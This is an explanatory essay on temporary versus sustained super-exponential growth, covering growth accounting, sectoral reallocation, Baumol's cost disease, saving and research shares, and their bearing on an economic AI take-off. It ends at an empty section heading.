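# Temporary and sustained super-exponential growth: resource reallocation, technological progress and AI take-off

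## What super-exponential growth is and where growth comes from

Economic growth is an increase in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually state it as a percentage per year. If that percentage stays the same, growth is exponential, and output doubles at regular intervals. If the percentage rises, growth is super-exponential, or accelerating. World output grew super-exponentially over most of the last ten thousand years, and some economists and AI researchers think it could do so again once machines can do most human work.

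When growth speeds up, watching output is not enough to tell whether it will keep speeding up or settle down after a few years. The table illustrates this with three imaginary economies that start with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 2% a year. In the first, the growth rate stays constant. In the second, it doubles every 25 years. In the third, growth is hyperbolic, which here means that the growth rate rises in proportion to output. Each cell gives output, then the growth rate at that moment.

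| Year | Constant rate | Rate doubles every 25 years | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| 25 | 165 (2%) | 206 (4%) | 200 (4%) |
| 40 | 223 (2%) | 433 (6%) | 500 (10%) |
| 45 | 246 (2%) | 599 (7%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| 50 | 272 (2%) | 871 (8%) | no finite value |

After 25 years the two accelerating economies look almost identical, and a statistician with real, noisy data could not tell them apart. By year 50 one has grown almost ninefold, while output in the other, hyperbolic economy has grown without limit. This happens because every doubling of hyperbolic output also doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

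Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, gave names to these two patterns. In a "Type I" growth explosion the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, as in the column where it doubles every 25 years. In a "Type II" explosion output becomes infinite in finite time. The simplest equation that produces a Type II explosion is

dY/dt = c × Y^(1+φ)

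where Y is output, c is a constant and φ is greater than zero. Starting from Y₀, output becomes infinite at the date 1/(cφY₀^φ). The hyperbolic column is the case φ = 1. If φ is exactly zero, growth is merely exponential, and if φ is negative, growth slows down. A lot therefore hangs on one exponent.

Neither name fits an economy whose growth rate rises from 2% to 5% and then stays there. Its growth is super-exponential while the rate is rising and exponential afterwards. During the rise, its figures might resemble either column showing accelerating growth.

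The best-known forecast based on a super-exponential curve concerned population rather than output. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to some two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that he did not believe this would happen but wanted to draw attention to population growth. The fit was still reasonable. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, using data up to 2023, found hyperbolic growth that began around 1700 and would reach infinity in 2030 if extrapolated. Population will not become infinite on either date. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points to the demographic transition, dated there to about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose. Nobody could have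 predicted this from the population curve alone. To judge whether an acceleration will last, we need to know what is causing it and whether that cause can run out.

### Inputs and technology

Economists look for causes of growth with a production function, an equation that relates output to what goes into it. A simplified version of the one that Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, works with is

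Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. The exponent α, about one third in rich countries, reflects how much capital matters relative to labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much output a given combination of capital and labour yields. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and raising A increases output without adding either.

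Growth accounting turns this into a sum:

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L

Statisticians can estimate output, capital and labour, but they can't measure A directly, so they find it by subtraction. If output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, then capital accounts for one percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 points for TFP.

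Jones broke down the growth of US output per hour from 1948 to 2013 into its sources. His method credits TFP with the extra machines that firms buy because better technology has enlarged the economy. Output per hour grew by 2.5% a year, and TFP contributed 2.0 percentage points, or 80%. Changes in the workforce, such as more schooling, contributed 0.3 points, and a rising ratio of capital to output contributed only 0.1.

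TFP covers whatever the other terms do not explain, so technology may account for less than 80% of growth. The economist Moses Abramovitz called TFP a "measure of our ignorance". Jones splits it into knowledge and everything else, which includes how well an economy allocates its resources. Suppose a worker leaves a farm where she produces $10,000 a year for an existing factory where she produces $30,000. Output rises even though the country has no more workers or machines than before and no new technology, and growth accounting records the gain as TFP. So a rise in measured TFP does not by itself show that technology has begun to improve faster.

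An input's size matters less for acceleration than whether it is accumulable, Davidson's term for an input that increases when output rises. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can build more of them. For most of history people were too, because more food meant more surviving children. Technology is accumulable if a larger economy produces more ideas. Suppose output doubles, and this causes capital, labour and TFP to double as well. Output in the equation above then quadruples, which raises the inputs further, so growth speeds up. Real feedback is weaker than in this example, since ideas may get harder to find, but the mechanism is the same. The demographic transition removed labour from this feedback loop, and capital and technology alone may be too weak to keep growth accelerating.

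How much the missing labour limits growth depends on how easily machines can replace it, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) gives everyday examples. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since an extra left shoe is useless alone. Food and other goods have an elasticity below 1, so when food was scarce, its price was so high that people spent a larger share of their incomes on it. Factory goods and handmade goods have an elasticity above 1, and people spent a larger share of their incomes on factory goods as these became plentiful.

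When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1, or at least no higher than 1. If an economy keeps adding machines while its workforce and technology stay the same, growth in output per person will therefore fall to zero.

Automation can ease this constraint by shifting work from labour, which does not grow with output, to capital, which does. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, production consists of many tasks, and once a task is automated, a unit of capital can do what previously took a unit of labour. Machines also tend to improve faster than workers. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, task by task, the productivity of capital in key US sectors has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. But if automation is only partial,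 the tasks left to people can become bottlenecks. This happens when those tasks are essential and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, in which case progress on the other tasks adds less and less to output.

### Cause and duration

People who argue about accelerating growth often confuse what causes the acceleration with whether that cause will run out. The cause may be reallocation, which means moving existing workers, capital or spending to other uses while the technology in each stays the same, or it may be technological progress. Acceleration from either cause is temporary if the cause runs out and sustained if growth renews it.

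| Cause | Temporary | Sustained |
|---|---|---|
| Reallocation | East Asia's "miracle" growth, in which TFP rose surprisingly slowly | No clear example |
| Technological progress | The US productivity surge of 1995–2007 | World output before about 1880, if more people meant more ideas and more ideas meant more people |

The East Asian boom is an example of growth through reallocation because TFP grew slowly and most of the boom came from added capital, schooling and workers. A country can get these by shifting income from consumption to investment and people from home or farm to paid industrial work, but only until it has shifted all of its income and people.

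The American surge coincided with the spread of information technology. By Jones's figures, output per hour grew by 1.6% a year in 1990–1995, 3.0% in 1995–2000 and 2.7% in 2000–2007, then 1.7% in 2007–2013. TFP accounts for most of the rise and most of the fall. The Great Recession surely explains a large part of the slump, though Jones notes that some economists date the slowdown in TFP to 2003, well before the crisis. The acceleration was temporary even though its cause was technological.

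There is no example of sustained super-exponential growth from reallocation alone. The nearest candidate is an economy in which machines can do all the work, including building more machines, but technology has stopped improving. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) works through this case. Output grows exponentially as the machines multiply, perhaps very fast, but the growth rate eventually stops rising. Growth becomes super-exponential only if the machines also improve, so that, in the paper's description, robots double in number one year and triple the next. Reallocating work from people to machines might therefore raise the growth rate permanently without making it keep rising.

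*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly precise test of whether an acceleration in AI sustains itself. The test is whether technology grows faster when its level is higher, with outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power held fixed. AI progress that speeds up only while companies keep buying more chips fails this test. The paper's rough calculation suggests that AI fails at present, though the feedback from the level of technology to its growth seems to be getting stronger. The paper adds that AI could pass the test at one time and fail it later, because bottlenecks can weaken the feedback.

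Even "sustained" growth would follow one of these curves only for a while, until land, energy or something else limited it. Trammell and Korinek point out that physics presumably rules out infinite output, and that it rules out eternal growth at even a modest exponential rate. Growth could still continue for a long time before reaching such limits. In the later version of their paper, they note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, which it need not, people would use energy as fast as sunlight delivers it after a little under 300 years of 3% annual growth, or about 33 years of 30% annual growth.

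### Two facts about the past

Both sides of the argument about AI and growth can appeal to history, and they appeal to different parts of it.

Sceptics point to the steadiness of growth in the leading economies. Inflation-adjusted US output per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, and Jones puts the average growth rate at about 2% a year. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all arrived during this period. Growth was a little slower before 1929 (1.76%) than between 1929 and 2007 (2.23%), but it has not climbed since. It averaged 2.5% from 1950 to 1973 and 1.8% from 1973 to 1995. The Great Depression cut output per person by nearly 20% in four years, but the economy was passing its old peak by 1939. Conversable Economist's August 2026 blog post, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, still puts average growth since 1870 at 2%.

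Over longer periods, growth has accelerated rather than held steady. In Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States together, output per person fell slightly over the first thousand years of the common era. It grew by 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24% between 1820 and 1900, and 1.94% between 1900 and 2006. Growth in total world output has also accelerated. According to the series that Davidson uses, it first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took over six thousand years and the next took about five hundred. Simply extending the pattern gives growth of 30% a year within a few decades, and a curve fitted to the whole series reaches infinity by 2047.

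These facts are consistent because growth in world output includes population growth and catch-up by poorer countries, while the 2% figure is for output per person in a country at the frontier. The older numbers are also much less reliable than the recent ones, which is why Davidson gives the steady trend more weight for the near future and the accelerating trend more weight over longer spans. He does not rule out growth above 30% a year this century, which he calls explosive growth, but he would not confidently expect it based on the two trends alone. That seems about right, since the long record shows that growth rates can rise a great deal but not that they are due to rise again.

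### The claim about AI take-off

An AI take-off is a period in which AI raises economic or technological growth far above its present rate. In one common scenario, it starts inside AI companies, where AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes the position that such systems could compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps before they affect the wider economy.

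Investors can move money into data centres, and companies can move engineers into AI, but these shifts end when there is nothing left to move. On this view, a real take-off requires a change in the process that generates new technology.

The argument may be correct about growth that keeps accelerating, but it is less clear that a take-off has to keep accelerating. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, however, Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but expects the tasks that machines do badly to slow the acceleration. The claim therefore depends on how far the growth rate could rise before a reallocation was complete, and on whether new technology would renew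 the acceleration or only prolong it for a while.

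## Moving workers and spending from one sector to another

Growth can speed up when workers move to sectors where each of them produces more, or when spending shifts to sectors where productivity grows faster. Moving workers raises output once (a level effect), while shifting spending can keep the growth rate higher even after the shift ends (a growth effect). Either way, growth accelerates only while the shares of workers or spending are changing, so the question is how much it can speed up before they settle.

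### Workers who move to where they produce more

Moving workers to more productive sectors can make a country's economy grow even if no sector becomes more productive. The development economist W. Arthur Lewis noted this in 1954, as Gollin and Kaboski (2024) recount in *New Views of Structural Transformation*.

Suppose a farm worker produces 1 unit a year, a factory worker produces 4, and neither figure ever changes. If a share s of workers are in factories, output per worker is 1 + 3s. Raising that share from 10% to 90% increases output per worker from 1.3 to 3.7, or 2.85 times. If the move takes 40 years, output per worker grows by about 2.6% a year on average. This source of growth is then nearly used up, because moving the last 10% of workers would raise output by only another 8%.

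Growth does not accelerate for the whole 40 years either. Suppose the move follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then slowing down.

| Year | Workers in factories | Growth of output per worker at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.3% |
| 14 | 34% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 50% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 75% | 1.9% |
| 40 | 90% | 0.8% |

The growth rate rises for about 14 years and falls for the other 26. It peaks when a third of the workers are in factories, before the flow of workers peaks, because each new factory worker adds the same three units to a growing total. Data from only the first 14 years would show super-exponential growth.

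The growth rate depends on the speed of the move as much as on the productivity gap. If the same workers moved in four years instead of 40, output per worker would grow by 30% a year for those four years without any new technology, which meets the threshold for explosive growth. Real workforces move much more slowly. Rapone (2025), in *From Agriculture to Services*, finds that the share of workers in farming fell by almost 30 percentage points in developing countries between 1990 and 2018. Even that was fast by historical standards, since the American share fell by only 18 points in the three decades after 1900.

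McMillan and Rodrik (2011), in *Globalization, Structural Change and Productivity Growth*, calculated how much output per worker would rise in poor countries if their workers were distributed across sectors as in rich countries, while productivity in each sector stayed at its 2005 level. India's output per worker would more than double, China's would almost triple, and Ethiopia's would rise sixfold. A tripling spread over 40 years would add about 2.7 percentage points a year to growth.

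McMillan and Rodrik warn against taking these numbers literally. In Malawi, a miner produces 136 times as much as a farmer, but mines employ few people and could not employ the rest of the country's workers. Even if the numbers are taken at face value, such reallocation would close at most about a fifth of the productivity gap between developing and rich countries. The rest comes from lower productivity within each sector.

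The gains from moving also shrink as a country gets richer, because productivity differs less between sectors in rich countries than in poor ones. Very poor countries are a partial exception. They have few modern industries at first, so the productivity gap between farming and everything else widens as those industries grow. McMillan and Rodrik estimate that it stops widening when output per worker reaches about $9,000 (in 2000 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices), which is between India's and China's levels in 2005. Until then, the new industries create opportunities for reallocation. Without them, the movement of workers would close the gap.

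### What such moves have contributed

To find out how much of a country's growth came from reallocation, economists use a shift-share decomposition. McMillan and Rodrik's version is

ΔY = Σ θᵢ Δyᵢ + Σ yᵢ Δθᵢ

Here Y is output per worker in the whole economy, yᵢ is output per worker in sector i, θᵢ is that sector's share of workers, and Δ is the change over the period. The first sum uses θᵢ at the start of the period, so it gives the growth that would have occurred if nobody had changed sector. The second uses yᵢ at the end of the period and gives the contribution of workers changing sector, which McMillan and Rodrik call structural change.

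If farm productivity in the earlier farms-and-factories example rises from 1 to 1.2, factory productivity from 4 to 5, and the factories' share of workers from 10% to 20%, output per worker goes from 1.3 to 1.96, a gain of 0.66. The within-sector part of this gain is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, and the structural part is 5 × 0.1 − 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.38. The Asian Development Bank Institute's *Productivity Growth Decomposition* splits the structural part further, into moves towards sectors with higher productivity (0.30 here) and moves towards sectors with faster productivity growth (0.08).

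McMillan and Rodrik applied their formula to 38 countries and nine sectors for 1990–2005. The table gives their results in percentage points a year. The regional figures are simple averages, so Hong Kong counts as much as China.

| | Growth of output per worker | Within sectors | Structural change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8.78 | 7.79 | 0.99 |
| Asia | 3.87 | 3.31 | 0.57 |
| High-income countries | 1.46 | 1.54 | −0.09 |
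| Latin America | 1.35 | 2.24 | −0.88 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.86 | 2.13 | −1.27 |

Structural change accounts for 61% of the difference between Asian and African growth, but for less than a sixth of Asia's own growth. It contributed most in Thailand, where it accounted for 1.67 percentage points of the 3.05% annual growth. Thailand is a useful benchmark because it had large productivity gaps between sectors and workers left agriculture quickly, with the sector's share of employment falling by some 20 percentage points over the period.

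In Latin America and Africa, workers on average moved from more productive to less productive sectors. Argentine manufacturing lost workers while personal and government services, among the least productive sectors, gained them. In Zambia, agriculture's share of employment rose by more than 20 percentage points, "if the numbers are to be believed" (McMillan and Rodrik). Output per worker in Zambia fell slightly, even though productivity growth within sectors contributed 7.6 percentage points a year. In an update of the study, McMillan, Rodrik and Verduzco-Gallo (2014) find that structural change added to African productivity growth after 2000.

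Latin America's longer record suggests that an acceleration can also end while there is still plenty to gain from reallocation. McMillan and Rodrik report calculations by the Inter-American Development Bank, which used a coarser breakdown into three sectors. Between 1950 and 1975, output per worker in the region grew by almost 4% a year, and about half of that came from structural change. Between 1990 and 2005, productivity within sectors grew by 1.8% a year, as fast as in the earlier period, but structural change subtracted 0.2 points. Displaced factory workers seem to have ended up in less productive jobs.

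A large farm workforce does not guarantee fast reallocation. When McMillan and Rodrik compared countries, the share of workers in agriculture in 1990 predicted the later contribution of structural change only after they controlled for reliance on exports of raw materials, which employ few people. Contributions were also larger in countries with undervalued currencies and flexible labour markets. The comparison used 38 observations, and McMillan and Rodrik present it as a first pass through the data, not as proof of causation.

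### China's move out of agriculture

Structural change accounts for only 0.99 of the 8.78 percentage points of China's annual growth, or 11%, even though China looks like the best case for growth through reallocation. In 2005 a Chinese farm worker produced about $2,600 a year, compared with an average of about $9,500 for the whole economy, and people had been leaving farming for decades.

The other 89%, the within-sector term, covers more than technology. It includes new machines and buildings, so the result is compatible with the view that East Asia grew mainly by adding capital. It also includes moves between firms in the same sector, such as a worker leaving an inefficient steel mill for a better one. These moves may have mattered a good deal. McMillan and Rodrik cite a study of manufacturing plants in China and India by Hsieh and Klenow, which estimates that removing the excess spread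 in productivity between plants would close between a third and a half of the two countries' gap with the United States in manufacturing TFP.

The decomposition can also miss part of the gain from moving workers off the land. For example, ten people might work on a farm that needs only six and produce 10 units together. If four of them leave for factories, where they produce 4 units each, the remaining six still harvest 10. Output rises from 10 to 26, or from 1 to 2.6 per worker, entirely because four people moved. But output per farm worker also rises, from 1 to 1.67, and the formula counts this as growth within agriculture. It attributes only 0.93 of the 1.6 gain per worker to structural change. If Chinese farms had surplus workers like this, the figure of 0.99 points is too low.

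### How much a worker gains by moving

There is also a serious reason to think such figures are too high, because they rest on average productivity, which can be a poor guide to what one more worker would produce. Power stations have very high output per worker because they contain so much equipment, and a farmer who took a job in one would add much less than the average. With a standard production function, the output an extra worker adds equals average output per worker times labour's share of income, and that share is low in capital-intensive sectors.

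McMillan and Rodrik accept this point for sectors such as utilities but doubt that it matters much for the comparison between farming and manufacturing. Manufacturing workers produce on average 2.3 times as much as farm workers in Africa, 2.8 times in Latin America and 3.9 times in Asia. After allowing for the return to land, McMillan and Rodrik see no clear sign that labour's share differs enough between the two sectors to explain these gaps, so they conclude that the gaps in what an extra worker would produce must be large as well.

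The workers themselves also differ between sectors. *What do we really know about growth in LMICs?*, a review of research on low- and middle-income countries written for the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Herrendorf and Schoellman's finding that people in agriculture have less skill and schooling than people outside it. This would explain their lower earnings even if anyone could change sector freely. The review also cites Hamory and colleagues, who followed the same people before and after they switched sectors and found that their wages rose by only 8% to 40% of the average wage gap between the sectors.

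In the example of farms and factories, if each worker who moves gains only 8% to 40% of the 3-unit gap, moving 80% of the workforce raises output per worker by 15% to 74%, compared with 185% in the simple calculation. Over 40 years, that is 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points of growth a year instead of 2.6.

The economist David Lagakos replies that people who switch are unrepresentative. Many may live on the edge of a city and take farm work one day and other work the next, so their wages are a poor guide to what a family would earn if it left its village for good. The review finds this unconvincing and considers the question settled. It argues that the people who switch are probably those who benefit most, so their modest gains are an upper limit for everyone else.

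"Settled" seems too strong. According to research by Porzio and colleagues, which the review cites, half of the movement out of agriculture happens because young people start work in a different sector from their parents' generation. Wage records of people who switch in mid-career leave out this half. But the same research attributes a fifth of the whole movement to education, and part of what young people gain by starting elsewhere is presumably a return to their schooling. The true effect of moving a worker is probably well below the raw productivity gap, but the evidence does not establish how far below.

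### Spending that shifts to faster-growing sectors

So far the gain has come from differences in the level of productivity. Differences in its growth rate matter too, because the growth of the whole economy is an average of growth in its sectors:

g = Σ sᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is productivity growth in sector i, and sᵢ is that sector's share of total spending. If people spend more on goods from fast-growing sectors, g rises even though no sector has sped up.

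In a simple model with two sectors, labour is the only input and wages are equal. Productivity grows at rate g₁ in the slow sector and g₂ in the fast one, and s is the fast sector's share of spending. Each good's price equals its labour cost, so a worker's output has the same market value in both sectors. Moving a worker between them therefore does not immediately raise the value of output, and any change in growth must come from the shift in spending.

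Each year the fast sector's good becomes cheaper relative to the other good by g₂ − g₁. Let ε be the elasticity of substitution between the two goods. People respond to the lower price by buying more of the cheaper good, and the quantity they buy relative to the other good grows at the rate ε(g₂ − g₁). Spending is price times quantity, so relative spending on the fast sector, s/(1 − s), grows at the rate (ε − 1)(g₂ − g₁). It follows that the share itself changes by

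ds/dt = (ε − 1) s(1 − s)(g₂ − g₁)

With constant growth in each sector, g changes only because s does, and each unit of s adds g₂ − g₁ to growth. Therefore

dg/dt = (ε − 1) s(1 − s)(g₂ − g₁)²

Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, derive the corresponding rule for how workers move in a model with many sectors and capital. Workers move to the sectors with faster productivity growth if ε is above 1 and to the slower ones if ε is below 1. If ε is 1, employment shares do not change.

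The table applies the formula to sectors whose productivity grows at 1% and 5% a year. Each cell gives total growth, then the fast sector's share of spending.

| Year | ε = 2, fast sector starts at 10% | ε = 0.5, fast sector starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% (10%) | 3.0% (50%) |
| 50 | 2.8% (45%) | 2.1% (27%) |
| 100 | 4.4% (86%) | 1.5% (12%) |
| 150 | 4.9% (98%) | 1.2% (5%) |

When the goods are good substitutes, the growth rate more than triples over a century and a half. It never exceeds 5%, the fast sector's rate, because it is an average of the sectors' growth rates. It rises fastest when spending is evenly split between the sectors, and even then it takes about 25 years to gain one percentage point. Once nearly all spending is in the fast sector, the acceleration ends and growth is again roughly exponential, at a permanently higher rate (a growth effect).

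With more than two sectors, the formula becomes (ε − 1) times the variance of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. As spending concentrates in the fastest-growing sector, the variance falls to zero and the acceleration stops. It could continue only if new technology kept creating sectors that grew even faster.

The speed of this process depends on the square of the gap between the sectors' growth rates, so it is far quicker when one sector is booming. If productivity in the fast sector grows by 30% a year instead of 5%, again with ε = 2 and a starting share of 10%, growth of the whole economy climbs from 3.9% to 27% in about 15 years. So reallocation could quickly spread a boom in one sector to the rest of the economy if the other sectors' products were easy to replace, but it could not have produced the 30% growth itself. With ε = 0.5, growth of the whole economy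 would instead fall from 3.9% to 1.7% within ten years as spending moved away from the booming sector. Similar arithmetic applies when AI speeds up some tasks but not the complementary ones.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol argued that rich economies are on the path where the sectors' outputs are poor substitutes. He divided the economy into a "progressive" sector, which uses new technology, and a "stagnant" one, which uses only labour. In a typical stagnant service such as teaching, a teacher can't teach many more pupils than her predecessors did, but her pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or she will leave. Lessons therefore become increasingly expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying them anyway, education takes a growing share of spending and workers. Baumol expected this shift to slow growth, eventually to zero. Economists call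 the rising cost Baumol's cost disease, and many also use the name for the slowdown in growth.

Ngai and Pissarides also find that workers who make consumer goods and services gradually collect in the sector with the slowest TFP growth. But growth continues in their model, because a constant share of the workforce goes on making capital goods, which all sectors use. If productivity in making machines grows by 2% a year and capital's share of income is one third, machines per worker grow by 3% a year. This alone raises output per worker by 1% a year, even in a sector with no TFP growth.

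Ngai and Pissarides also find that total output grows at a steady rate throughout if households' willingness to postpone consumption takes a particular value. But they measure output in units of manufactured goods. If we measure it using the prices of everything people buy, as in g = Σ sᵢgᵢ, growth slows as the slow sectors expand, though it doesn't fall to zero. Rapone likewise notes that whether shifting shares are compatible with steady growth depends on how one adjusts output for prices.

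Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found Baumol's pattern in US industry data for 1948–2001. The prices of technologically stagnant sectors clearly rose relative to those of other sectors, while their real output grew more slowly. The theory predicts this when ε is between 0 and 1, in which case people also spend relatively more on the stagnant services.

Shifts between sectors have slowed growth noticeably but modestly. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2012) calculated that US productivity per hour worked, adjusted for workers' skills, would have grown 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year faster between 1947 and 2010 if the mix of sectors had not changed. They describe this as in the same range as Nordhaus's estimates.

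*Structural change and productivity slowdown*, a later Centre for Economic Policy Research column by the same economists, finds that annual productivity growth was 0.9 percentage points lower in 1987–2007 than in 1947–1967. If the sector mix had stayed as it was in 1947 and productivity in each sector had grown at its actual rate, the drop would have been 0.6 points. The shift in the mix therefore explains a third of the slowdown, and slower growth within sectors explains the rest.

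Critics have questioned how far such results support Baumol's prediction. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) sets out two of their objections. First, statisticians may underestimate the productivity of services, because their output is hard to count. Second, firms buy many services, such as transport or accounting, as inputs to other products. When haulage becomes slightly more efficient, the goods on the lorry become slightly cheaper to supply, so even slow progress in haulage adds to progress in manufacturing. Spending more on such services therefore need not slow growth. This second objection does not apply to services that households buy directly, such as haircuts, or to services with no productivity growth.

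Developing countries now face a version of the same problem early in their development. Rapone finds that nearly all the workers who left farming between 1990 and 2018 went into services, whereas many American workers had gone into manufacturing a century earlier. A farmer who becomes a shop assistant may produce more immediately, but productivity in services then grows slowly. In Rapone's model, fitted to two centuries of American data, halving the peak share of workers in manufacturing lowers today's output per person by 10% and the growth rate by 6.5%, so growth of 2% a year would become about 1.9%. The model assumes that productivity growth in services is limited, but other economists think services can lead growth better than this assumption allows.

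The CEPR column forecasts that Baumol's disease will slow productivity growth in rich countries less in future than it has since the war. Its model separates goods from two groups of services, one with fast productivity growth, such as air transport, and one with slow growth, such as restaurants. Goods and services are poor substitutes, so spending continues to move from goods to services. But the two groups of services can replace each other fairly well, so as the slow ones become more expensive, people turn increasingly to the fast ones. The model projects that over the next 60 years, Baumol's disease will reduce productivity growth by less than half as much as it did in the postwar period. This projection leaves out capital and assumes that each group's recent productivity trend continues. It still implies that shifts in spending will slow growth. They could accelerate growth only if people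 devoted a rising share of spending to the fastest-growing industries, and American spending has moved the other way since 1947.

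## Putting a larger share of income into investment and research

A country can also grow faster by consuming less of its income and spending the difference on machines and buildings or on research. Either will eventually make it richer than it would otherwise have been. In the standard models, neither raises the long-run growth rate, but an economy can take decades to reach its new level of income, and it grows faster until then.

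### Investing more

Economists usually analyse saving with a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. Technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, people invest a fixed share s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year:

dK/dt = sY − δK

In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), Krugman shows how growth from investment alone slows, using an example with no technological progress and no new workers. Each worker starts with $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 a year, and the equipment earns a 40% return. If people invest 20% of output, they add $2,000 of equipment per worker in the first year, which raises output by $800, or 8%. By the time equipment per worker has doubled, output has risen only to $14,000 and the return has dropped to perhaps 25% or 30%. Investing 20% of output then makes the economy grow by only 5% or 6% a year.

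With technological progress and a growing workforce, growth settles at a positive rate that depends on both, and capital and output then grow equally fast. At that point, output per worker is proportional to s^(α/(1−α)), where s is the saving rate and α is capital's share of income. If α is one third, the exponent is one half, so doubling the saving rate eventually multiplies output per worker by √2, a gain of about 41%. Doubling the capital stock alone would add only 26%. Doubling the saving rate adds more because people also invest part of the extra output, and they end up with 2.8 times as much capital.

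The table shows an economy's transition after the share of income it invests jumps from 15% to 30%. Its workforce grows by 1% a year, technology adds 2% a year to output per worker, and 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Years after the jump | Growth of output per worker | Output per worker relative to its old path |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 4.7% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 1.19 |
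| 20 | 2.6% | 1.29 |
| 30 | 2.3% | 1.34 |
| 50 | 2.1% | 1.39 |
| Eventually | 2.0% | 1.41 |

Growth accelerates only at the moment of the jump and then slows for decades. Consumption falls by 18% when people start saving more and takes about 12 years to return to the path it would otherwise have followed.

Even if people invested all their income, total output would grow by only about 18% a year at first, well below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, and would eventually reach about 2.6 times the level it would otherwise have had. This limit applies to any investment boom, including the present one in AI, as long as capital's share of income stays near one third.

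### Moving people into research

Research looks more promising, because any number of people can use the same idea. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) compares a computer with the code for a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, but on the number of machines per worker.

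If the share of people doing research rises and then stays at its new level, the growth rate rises only temporarily, because ideas get harder to find and each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. The parameter β measures how quickly this happens. TFP eventually rises in proportion to the research share raised to the power 1/β. With β = 3.1, close to the value of about 3 that Jones gives for the American economy, a tenfold rise in the share raises TFP by a factor of 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1.

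The path of growth during the transition depends on how quickly people move into research. In the table, TFP initially grows by 1% a year because the number of researchers grows by 3.1% a year. The share of people doing research then rises tenfold, either overnight or at a steady percentage rate over 50 years.

| Year | TFP growth if the share rises overnight | TFP growth if it rises over 50 years |
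|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 70 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.1% |

In both cases, TFP ends up 2.1 times as high as on its old path. If the share rises gradually, growth is super-exponential for half a century, though it barely speeds up in the last 20 years. Growth starts to slow as soon as the share stops rising, and stays above 1% only while the economy is adjusting.

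The length of this adjustment depends on β. Jones calculates that growth would take 14 years to fall halfway from 2% to a long-run rate of 1% if β = 3, and 203 years if β = 0.2, his figure for computer chips. A temporary acceleration in a field where ideas remain fairly easy to find could therefore last longer than a human lifetime.

The share of people working in research cannot exceed 100%, but it is far below that now. According to Jones, the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, or one or two in every thousand. A sudden shift into research could produce explosive growth only briefly, if at all. On the assumptions behind the table, a thirtyfold rise overnight, to about 4% of the population, would lift TFP growth to 30%, but it would drop to 16% within a year and below 10% within two and a half years. This estimate is optimistic because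 it assumes that thirty times as many researchers would make discoveries thirty times as fast, when many of them would duplicate each other's work and the new ones would need years of training.

Jones considers slower changes that might plausibly happen. As China, India and other countries develop, the number of researchers in the world could grow three- or sevenfold, which would eventually make incomes 1.44 or 1.91 times as high. If half that effect arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. He also cites Brouillette's estimate that removing the barriers that keep women from becoming inventors could add up to 0.3 points a year to US growth over the next century. These gains would be large by the standards of economic policy but too small to look like a take-off.

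### Singapore and the Soviet Union

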